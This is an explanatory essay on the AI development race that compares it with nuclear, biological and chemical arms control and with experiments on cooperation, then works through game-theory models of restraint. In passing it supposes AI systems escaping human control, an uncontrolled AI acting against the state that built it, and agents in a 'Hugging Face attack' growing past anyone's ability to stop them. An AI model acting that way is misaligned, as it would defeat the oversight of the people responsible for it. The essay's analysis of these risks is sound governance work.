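Thirty developers would each have to cut their own risk from 2% to 0.2% for their combined risk to match that of three developers at 2%. The 2% is only an illustration, and real developers' risks would not be independent, because they would share methods and mistakes. But a larger group would also be harder to watch and to bring to an agreement.

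Partial restraint would still help in this model. If half of the 30 stopped, the yearly risk would fall from about 45% to about 26%, so the problem is partly one of aggregate effort. The benefit would shrink if the other half used the opportunity to move faster.

For now, few developers can build a frontier model because training one takes so much compute. That number could grow if training became cheaper or someone stole a finished model. An agreement among a handful of companies and their governments might therefore work today and fail a few years later, even if all of them kept it.

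## Have rival states restrained themselves over dangerous weapons?

Rival states have restrained themselves over dangerous weapons several times, but usually late and only in part. Cooperation is harder over weapons than over smallpox or CFCs because governments want weapons. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack or put pressure on its neighbours, and if it gives them up while a rival secretly keeps a few, it may end up worse off. Each side therefore wants proof that the other is keeping its promises. Verification often requires governments to let a rival's inspectors into places they would rather keep closed.

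### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. The offer grew out of a report by government advisers under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The advisers doubted that inspections alone would work, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and an inspector would have to guess which use the government intended. They proposed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's idea of an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

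President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the advisers had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. But Baruch insisted on penalties, and in his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also wanted to prevent the five great powers from using their UN Security Council vetoes to protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate.

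The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to disarm first and introduce compliance checks later. His draft treaty would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month.

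| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
| Later steps | Hand dangerous activities to the Authority in stages | Pass national laws against violations, then consider international checks |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once the control system works | Before international checks begin |
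| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Stays in force |

Gromyko's and Baruch's plans would each have left one side exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American conventional forces were also shrinking rapidly while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process halfway after giving up very little.

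To put rough numbers on the problem, suppose a completed agreement is worth 1 to a state, but the state loses 4 if it disarms first and the other side then backs out. If *q* is the chance that the other side follows through, going first pays only when:

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 4

So *q* must be above 80%, and the two governments trusted each other far less than that. If they split the deal into ten equal steps, and each waited for the other to match a step before taking the next, only a tenth of the loss, 0.4, would be at risk at any time. Then *q* would need to exceed only about 29%. Baruch did propose stages, but they were far from equal, since the Soviets would make disclosures early and the Americans would give up their bombs last. Equal trades were also hard to find because only one side had bombs.

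The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned in October that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. On 30 December the UN commission running the talks adopted a report containing Baruch's main proposals. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

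A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Even the quarrel over the veto may have mattered little, since the only real penalty for a great power would have been war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

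### What changed after the Cuban missile crisis

The world's nuclear arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to war. Messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. It did not limit weapons, and neither side gave up anything by using it. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents is a similar step.

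In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Years of talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections, because governments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The negotiators left underground tests out and banned the kinds that each side could detect from a distance. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public for years, but the three countries went on testing underground.

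President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China's first nuclear test in 1964 made the warning more credible. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they could develop nuclear energy, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

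Countries could accept these inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector learns little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would let them show Moscow they weren't secretly building a bomb.

Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The total is far below Kennedy's figures, but he was describing a danger rather than making a firm prediction, so we can't credit the treaty with the whole difference.

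Meanwhile, the superpowers' arsenals kept growing. In the early 1980s, both sides had new medium-range missiles in Europe or were preparing to station them there, and many people feared another crisis. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet Union began to accept the kind of inspections it had long refused. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700, while inspectors from the other side watched.

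The inspections had an end date, which limited what the inspectors could learn about other weapons. After that, each country would rely on its own intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Still, inspected nuclear agreements had become fairly common. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War.

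### The end of New START

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, according to NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, the two largest. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and the right to inspect the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so verification had stopped well before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

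Before New START expired, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States wants a new agreement instead. The day after the treaty expired, US official Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty "with only one nuclear power" no longer made sense, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

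Trump wants to include China in nuclear arms limits, but China refuses because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have (The New Arab, *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms*, 2026). China's argument resembles the Soviet Union's in 1946, that a country that is behind has little reason to accept limits that could keep it there. But the United States can't easily promise to stay at its present level while a third country catches up, and balanced limits are much harder to write for three countries than for two.

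Now that the treaty capping their nuclear warheads has lapsed, the United States and Russia could each load hundreds more onto their existing missiles within a few years, according to analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Neither country now has inspectors who could tell whether the other is doing so. The treaty's end does not mean that either has started a rapid build-up.

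### Biological and chemical weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against itself, as Baruch had feared.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme also produced smallpox virus as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had proposed the campaign to eradicate the disease. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and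 killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, which checks chemical plants and monitors the destruction of weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. The system does not stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and, according to the inspectorate's investigators, used chemical weapons again afterwards. But the investigators could examine the evidence and publicly name the culprit, which outsiders could not do for the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

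Inspections explain only part of the difference. The chemical ban came after the Cold War, when the main rivals had less reason to cheat. A ban on biological weapons is also harder to check, because a laboratory needs little space, can grow a new stock from a tiny sample and may use the same equipment to make vaccines. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the biological convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

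### Scientists' pause at Asilomar

Scientists have also restrained themselves without waiting for governments. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered microbes might escape and spread disease. Researchers generally complied, although nobody could force them to.

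About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976. The agency paid for much of the research, so scientists who ignored the rules could lose their funding.

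The pause was short, and scientists gave up fairly little because the field was small, most of the researchers worked at universities, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda. At the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to use the new genetic methods for weapons. The scientists' restraint reduced the risk of accidents in their own laboratories, but it did not constrain a government that wanted dangerous organisms as weapons.

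### Did treaties, deterrence or luck prevent nuclear war?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Supporters of treaties point out that inspections gave each superpower a reliable idea of what the other had, so neither had to plan for the worst. But the deepest cuts came around the end of the Cold War, when the rivalry was already fading, which weakens the case for crediting treaties. In 1991 the American and Soviet leaders withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty.

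Another explanation is deterrence, the fear that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. This fits the relationship between the superpowers well, but it does less to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or why many countries that could build a bomb never did. Some of those countries, though, had a powerful ally's promise of protection.

The weapons may also have been less useful than one would expect from their numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, more warheads add little. The superpowers therefore lost little security by cutting tens of thousands of them. Chemical weapons do much less damage to troops with protective equipment, and a disease spreads slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. But the Soviet programme shows that states do not always restrain themselves, even when a weapon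 is of limited use.

Rival states have avoided nuclear war partly through luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked the captain out of firing it. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

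Eighty-one years without nuclear war can't show how large the risk was. If the risk was 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long was 0.99^81, or about 44%, and if it was 0.1% a year, the chance was about 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure.

A mixture of these explanations seems most plausible. Deterrence and the low value of extra warheads gave the superpowers reasons to stop, and treaties let each do so with less fear that the other would cheat. They also needed luck to get that far, because they took almost 18 years after Hiroshima just to agree on a hotline.

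### Where the comparison with AI fails

Any agreement on AI would face some of the old difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That was one of the main Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan. A few researchers have nevertheless revived the idea of an international authority like the one Acheson and Lilienthal proposed.

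But governments owned nearly all early nuclear technology, and private companies develop most frontier AI. An agreement between states would bind those companies only if each state enforced it at home. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that international organizations such as the UN are poorly suited to including private companies directly, and that there was no political support for an AI version of the IAEA. Several serious incidents since then may have changed that, but including companies is still difficult.

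AI is also worth far more to the rest of the economy than enriched uranium. Most businesses hardly noticed limits on uranium, but limits on AI could affect software, science and much else. AI's mix of military and civilian uses is closer to that of spacecraft. The superpowers tried several times in the 1970s and 1980s to ban anti-satellite weapons. They failed partly because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and inspectors close enough to tell the difference might have learned other military secrets. Inspecting an AI model could pose the same problem, since the same model may write business software and help plan cyberattacks.

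AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb must obtain uranium or plutonium, which takes large and conspicuous plants. A thief who copies a finished AI model leaves the owner's copy in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every stolen copy. Toby Ord argues that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as the wartime atomic bomb project's, so rivals would stay close behind. But training a frontier model still requires large numbers of specialized chips, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes rules on such training as relatively practical to verify.

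Zaidi and Dafoe add that the benefits of better AI have no obvious limit, whereas extra warheads eventually became nearly worthless. A government may therefore never feel that its AI is good enough. People had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before the first talks on control began, while the evidence that uncontrolled AI is dangerous still consists largely of arguments and small-scale incidents.

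Agreement on AI could in one respect be easier than agreement on nuclear weapons, because an uncontrolled AI system might act against the state that built it, which a nuclear weapon does not do. This helps only if governments believe the danger applies to their own systems, and a government that trusts its safeguards may still go ahead with development.

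## Does a common enemy make people cooperate?

On 21 September 1987, President Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if humanity faced an alien threat. He then asked whether an alien force was not already here, in the form of war (Reagan Library, 1987).

The speech itself gives some reason to doubt him. The United States and the Soviet Union had lived with the danger of nuclear war since 1949. Reagan announced that they had agreed in principle on what became the INF Treaty, but he also demanded that the Soviet Union leave Afghanistan and accused it of making false claims about the US Navy. The shared danger may have helped produce a treaty, but their differences remained.

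An uncontrolled AI system would resemble Reagan's aliens more than nuclear weapons do, because it would not be acting for any country. Nobody can test in advance how people would respond to it, but researchers have studied smaller versions of the question in summer camps, former war zones and laboratories.

### Rival groups at summer camp

Between 1949 and 1954, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran three experiments at American summer camps to find out what sets groups against each other and what reconciles them. The best known, in 1954, involved 22 boys at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. They were about 11 or 12 years old, came from similar, stable families and didn't know one another. Sherif's team split them into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and let each settle in separately. Then the groups competed in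 a tournament for prizes, and they were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins.

Bringing the boys together for meals, a film and fireworks only gave them new chances to fight. The researchers then set problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply ran short, the boys had to pool their resources for a film they wanted, and the only vehicle that could fetch their food needed repair. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the share of boys' chosen friends who came from the other side rose from almost none to 23% in one group and 36% in the other. The harshest judgements, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21% of ratings to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

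*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes how the boys cooperated on the first shared tasks but went back to quarrelling as soon as they had finished. Their hostility faded only after a series of these tasks.

None of these tasks involved an enemy. Sherif had used a common enemy at the 1949 camp, and it did unite the groups. He left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. Robbers Cave is therefore evidence that rivals can come together over a shared problem, whereas Reagan's claim was about a common enemy.

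The psychologist and writer Gina Perry has studied the camps and interviewed some of the boys. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that the staff intervened heavily. They inflated scores to increase the rivalry and supplied matches for burning a flag. They also let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared that the homesick boys would fall apart and want to leave if they lost.

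A similar camp in New York State had failed the year before. The boys made friends before the staff divided them into Panthers and Pythons, and the staff struggled to turn the groups against each other. When some clothes disappeared, the boys blamed a mix-up at the laundry, according to Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018). When someone cut down the Panthers' flag, each Python swore on a Bible that he hadn't done it. Finally, some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. The boys helped put it back up and began to suspect the adults.

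According to a review of Perry's book in Australian Book Review, Sherif abandoned his 1953 camp study and then suppressed it. "Suppressed" seems too strong, because he mentions the camp in his own summary and cites a paper about it. But he based his conclusions on the other two camps.

The failed camp is good evidence that competition does not reliably turn friends into enemies, even when adults encourage it. It offers little evidence on whether shared tasks can reconcile hostile groups, because these boys never became hostile. The evidence for reconciliation comes mainly from two groups at one camp, Robbers Cave, with no comparison groups left to get over the quarrel without shared tasks. Perry also reports that the Robbers Cave boys were relieved when the conflict ended, so they may have needed little persuading.

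### Cooperation among survivors of war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal. Those who had experienced more violence tended to be more active in their communities and more generous in experiments, often years after the fighting ended.

People exposed to war showed most of this generosity to their own side. In experimental games, exposure to war raised cooperative behaviour towards insiders, such as people from the same village, by about 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations. The increase towards outsiders was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person exposed to war was more cooperative towards insiders than about 60% of less exposed people, and more cooperative towards outsiders than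 about 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure for outsiders is less certain because it comes from only four sets of results, compared with 12 for insiders.

Two studies from Sierra Leone illustrate this pattern. Eight years after the civil war, people who had directly experienced violence were less selfish towards others in their own village than those who had not, by 23 percentage points, but they were no more generous to people from a distant village. Among young street footballers, those with more exposure to the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other, people with more exposure to violence trusted others in their village less.

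These studies cannot fully separate cause from coincidence. For example, armed groups may have targeted families that were already more active in their communities. The studies all compare people within a society, so they can't show how war affects the society as a whole. Bauer and colleagues also found similar effects among victims of crime, which suggests that a common enemy may not be the main cause. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, a later natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, found that exposure to violence did not by itself make the men more cooperative but did make them favour their own group, which gives even less support to Reagan's hope.

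If people mainly help insiders, cooperation depends largely on who counts as an insider. Bauer and colleagues tentatively suggest that an attack from outside may strengthen an existing national identity. Reagan's claim requires people to extend that loyalty to all of humanity, which no war could test because the enemy was always human.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Laboratory games can test whether people cooperate against a shared danger when there is no enemy. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 30 groups of six students played for money. Each player began with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability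 they had known from the start.

An equal share of the target was €20 each, half of what a player had. The table compares paying that share with paying nothing.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Left if everyone pays an equal share | Left on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

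At 10%, paying makes no sense even for the group as a whole, and at 50% paying and not paying are worth the same. The top row is more troubling because half the groups failed, though only narrowly, when everyone would have been five times better off if the group had paid. Each player could save money by paying less and hoping that others would make up the difference.

A group gains from paying for prevention if the probability of disaster is higher than the share of its wealth that prevention costs. In this game that share was one half, so the poor result at 10% does not mean that people ignore every 10% risk. If restraint on AI costs 2% of what a catastrophe would destroy, any risk above 2% justifies it.

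Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when players don't know. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the common pool earned each player €0.05. In the basic version, a group needed 150 chips to prevent a disaster that would cost each player €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

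| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided disaster | Average contribution per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm, but when groups did not know where the danger began, 16 of 20 contributed too little to have any chance of escaping it. These groups saw the danger, since they proposed higher targets than the other groups did, but they gave only about half of what they had pledged.

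This is because contributing is also in a player's own interest, as long as the others contribute. Suppose the players know that they need 150 chips, and nine of them have contributed 15 each. The tenth can complete the total with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. These chips earn the player €0.75, so contributing costs a net €5.25 and prevents a loss of €15.

Now suppose that the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, with equal probability. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. For one player, that is worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, plus the usual €0.05. For an expensive chip, the gains are:

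Gain to the buyer: €0.15 + €0.05 = €0.20

Gain to all ten players: 10 × €0.20 = €2

Uncertainty turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma because a €1 chip brings the group €2 but leaves its buyer €0.80 worse off.

A narrower range would change this. If the threshold lies somewhere within a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip is worth buying when:

€15/*w* + €0.05 > €1

This is true only if *w* is below about 16, far narrower than the 100 in the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) and found that cooperation generally held up when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

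### AI's unknown danger point

Nobody knows how capable a self-improving system could become before people lost control of it, or how much human checking would prevent that. METR could not tell whether Anthropic had crossed the company's own warning threshold, which measures the speed of research, not how close the danger is.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players had an easier task, because they knew the range and the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the odds either, but *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites another experiment that found no significant difference. With AI, people also disagree about whether there is a danger point at all.

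Experts disagree about whether losing control of AI would mean extinction or something milder. The games suggest that this disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the players cooperated well without knowing how large their loss would be. But even their smallest possible loss was worth preventing, and some people do not believe the same is true of AI.

Warnings could reduce uncertainty about where the threshold lies. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment with 240 players in groups of six. A warning accurate to within about 10% improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one with a 30% margin did not improve it. The attack on Hugging Face was a much vaguer warning than either, because it gave little idea of how much more capable the agents would have to be before nobody could stop them.

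These students could not inspect each other's accounts or punish someone who broke a pledge. Governments have more options. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But a state that holds back from an AI agreement may hope to overtake its rivals, whereas a player who held back only saved a few euros.

### Two wartime alliances

In the 1930s, China's Nationalist government under Chiang Kai-shek was fighting Mao Zedong's Communists while Japan took over parts of the country. In December 1936, two of Chiang's commanders kidnapped him in the city of Xi'an to make him stop the civil war and resist Japan. After Japan's full-scale invasion the following July, the two parties formed the Second United Front. The Communist army formally came under Nationalist command but kept its own leaders.

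The alliance largely broke down while the enemy was still there. In January 1941, Nationalist troops surrounded a Communist force of about 9,000 in southern Anhui province and killed or captured most of it. Both parties went on fighting Japan, but mostly separately, and both planned for the war they expected to fight against each other. Full-scale civil war resumed within a year of Japan's surrender in 1945, and the Communists won it in 1949.

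The alliance of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States held together better. Winston Churchill had opposed communism for more than 20 years, but he offered the Soviet Union help on the day Germany invaded it in June 1941. The United States sent the Soviet Union supplies worth about $11 billion, including hundreds of thousands of trucks and jeeps. The three countries also agreed on a broad strategy against Germany.

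Even so, the Americans and the British hid their atomic bomb project from Stalin, who learned about it from spies. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and within weeks Churchill had his military planners study a possible war against the Soviet Union. Thirteen months after the surrender, Baruch and Gromyko presented incompatible plans for controlling the bomb.

Both alliances faced a real common enemy, so that can't explain why one lasted longer. A likely reason is that the Nationalists and the Communists wanted to rule the same country. Any territory that one side took from Japan made it more dangerous to the other. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States fought mostly in different places, and each needed the others to keep fighting. Rivals in AI seem closer to the Chinese case, because what one rival learns about making AI safer or more capable may also help it get ahead of the others.

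A threat from AI would also last as long as somebody could build a dangerous system, and no surrender would end it, as one can end a war. An alliance against it would therefore have to survive years in which nothing terrible happened.

### Would people see AI as the enemy?

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) tested something close to Reagan's idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*. They expected thinking about robots to make the differences between people seem smaller. In six studies with more than 3,300 participants, reminders of robot workers reduced prejudice towards other human groups and made people more willing to accept their members as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, participants also divided wages more equally between their own group and others. A stronger sense of belonging to one humanity appeared to explain the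 effect.

Other research from the same year found the reverse. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) combined 12 studies of more than 31,000 people in the United States and Europe. People who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. In one experiment, automation also led participants to discriminate more against immigrants when deciding on layoffs.

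Both results may be right. A robot can remind people of what all humans have in common, but if it threatens their jobs, other people become competitors for the jobs that remain. Neither team studied fear of a catastrophe, and both published before chatbots became part of everyday life. Even if people become less prejudiced, they may still not accept limits on their own country's technology.

A more basic objection is that AI is useful to the people it threatens. It writes software, earns its developers billions of dollars and may give armies an advantage, and the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack needed AI to read the evidence. The alien threat Reagan imagined offered no such benefits, and at Robbers Cave everyone wanted the water back and nobody profited from the shortage.

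Human enemies have also divided their opponents by offering them something. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and split Poland with him. Wang Jingwei, a leading Nationalist, broke with Chiang and in 1940 became head of a Chinese government under Japanese control. An AI system would not need to negotiate such deals if companies and governments already expected to gain from using it.

CFCs were useful too, and countries still gave them up. With AI, people could keep using most systems and treat only those without human checks as the danger. That would make AI more like the water shortage in Sherif's experiment than like an alien invasion. Sherif's results suggest that rivals can cooperate on such a problem if neither can solve it alone, but a leading company or state may believe it can manage AI without its rivals' help.

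A government may also decide that the real enemy is a rival state with better AI, and that building the most powerful system first is self-defence. Fear of AI would then strengthen loyalty within each country, much as war made people more generous to their own villages and teams.

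## Why do rivals race towards a danger they all recognise?

A company or state may fear self-improving AI and still build it, because it also fears being the only one to hold back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that reasoning holds. This depends heavily on how bad the rivals think the danger is and on whether a second project would make the danger worse.

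### Conitzer's two-player game

Conitzer asked whether the race is really a Prisoner's Dilemma, a comparison people disputed at the October 2026 safety meeting. In his game, two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1. Each project also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. Expected damage is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 times the benefit gives an *r* of 10.

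Suppose that the damage adds up, so that two projects do twice as much harm as one. One player's payoffs are then:

| | The other starts | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Abstain | −*r* | 0 |

In both columns, starting changes the player's own result by 1 − *r*, so a player gains by starting if *r* is below 1, whatever the other player does. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above ½. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ½ and 1.

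Conitzer works through several values. The last column below uses a different assumption, that a second project adds no damage at all.

| This player, other player | *r* = ¼, damage adds up | *r* = ¾, damage adds up | *r* = 3/2, damage adds up | *r* = 3/2, damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Start, abstain | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Abstain, start | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
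| Abstain, abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players start at ¼ and at ¾, but they both gain at ¼ and both lose at ¾. At 3/2, if the damage adds up, starting does a player more harm than good, so each should abstain even if the other goes ahead.

A second project would add no damage if, for example, self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. With *r* at 3/2, there would then be two stable outcomes, both players abstaining or both starting, because each does best by matching the other.

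This is a Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet each hunter will stay at his post only if he trusts the others to stay at theirs.

Conitzer prefers a story about two people who rent the two halves of a house. Both like candles, but the house may be built of extremely flammable materials. If it is, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house. Someone living there alone would never take the risk. But if one tenant lights candles anyway, the other won't protect the house by going without them, and might as well enjoy them too.

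Conitzer finds this outcome crazy, since not lighting candles seems the obvious default. His best explanation is habit. Perhaps the neighbours always used tiny, harmless candles, and then one day the shops had only large ones. Similarly, AI developers are used to everyone pushing ahead, and may expect this to continue even though self-improvement has made it more dangerous. Conitzer thinks they should be able to agree on the safer course.

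### How much trust restraint requires

A player in the flammable house has to guess what the neighbour will do. Conitzer doesn't calculate how confident the player must be, but his payoffs contain the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the other player starts. Abstaining then brings −*r* × *p* on average, and starting brings 1 − *r*. Abstaining is better if:

*p* < (*r* − 1)/*r*

At *r* = 3/2, abstaining is the better choice only if the chance that the other player starts is below one-third. At *r* = 10, it is better as long as that chance is below 90%. So if both players believe the danger is large, they need much less trust in each other to hold back.

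*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous danger won't slow the race. It argues that a disaster that hits everyone equally appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. The same thing happens in Conitzer's game if the other player is certain to start. Starting then yields 1 − *r* and abstaining yields −*r*, so starting is better by 1 however large *r* is. But if the other player might abstain, the damage no longer cancels, because abstaining could prevent it.

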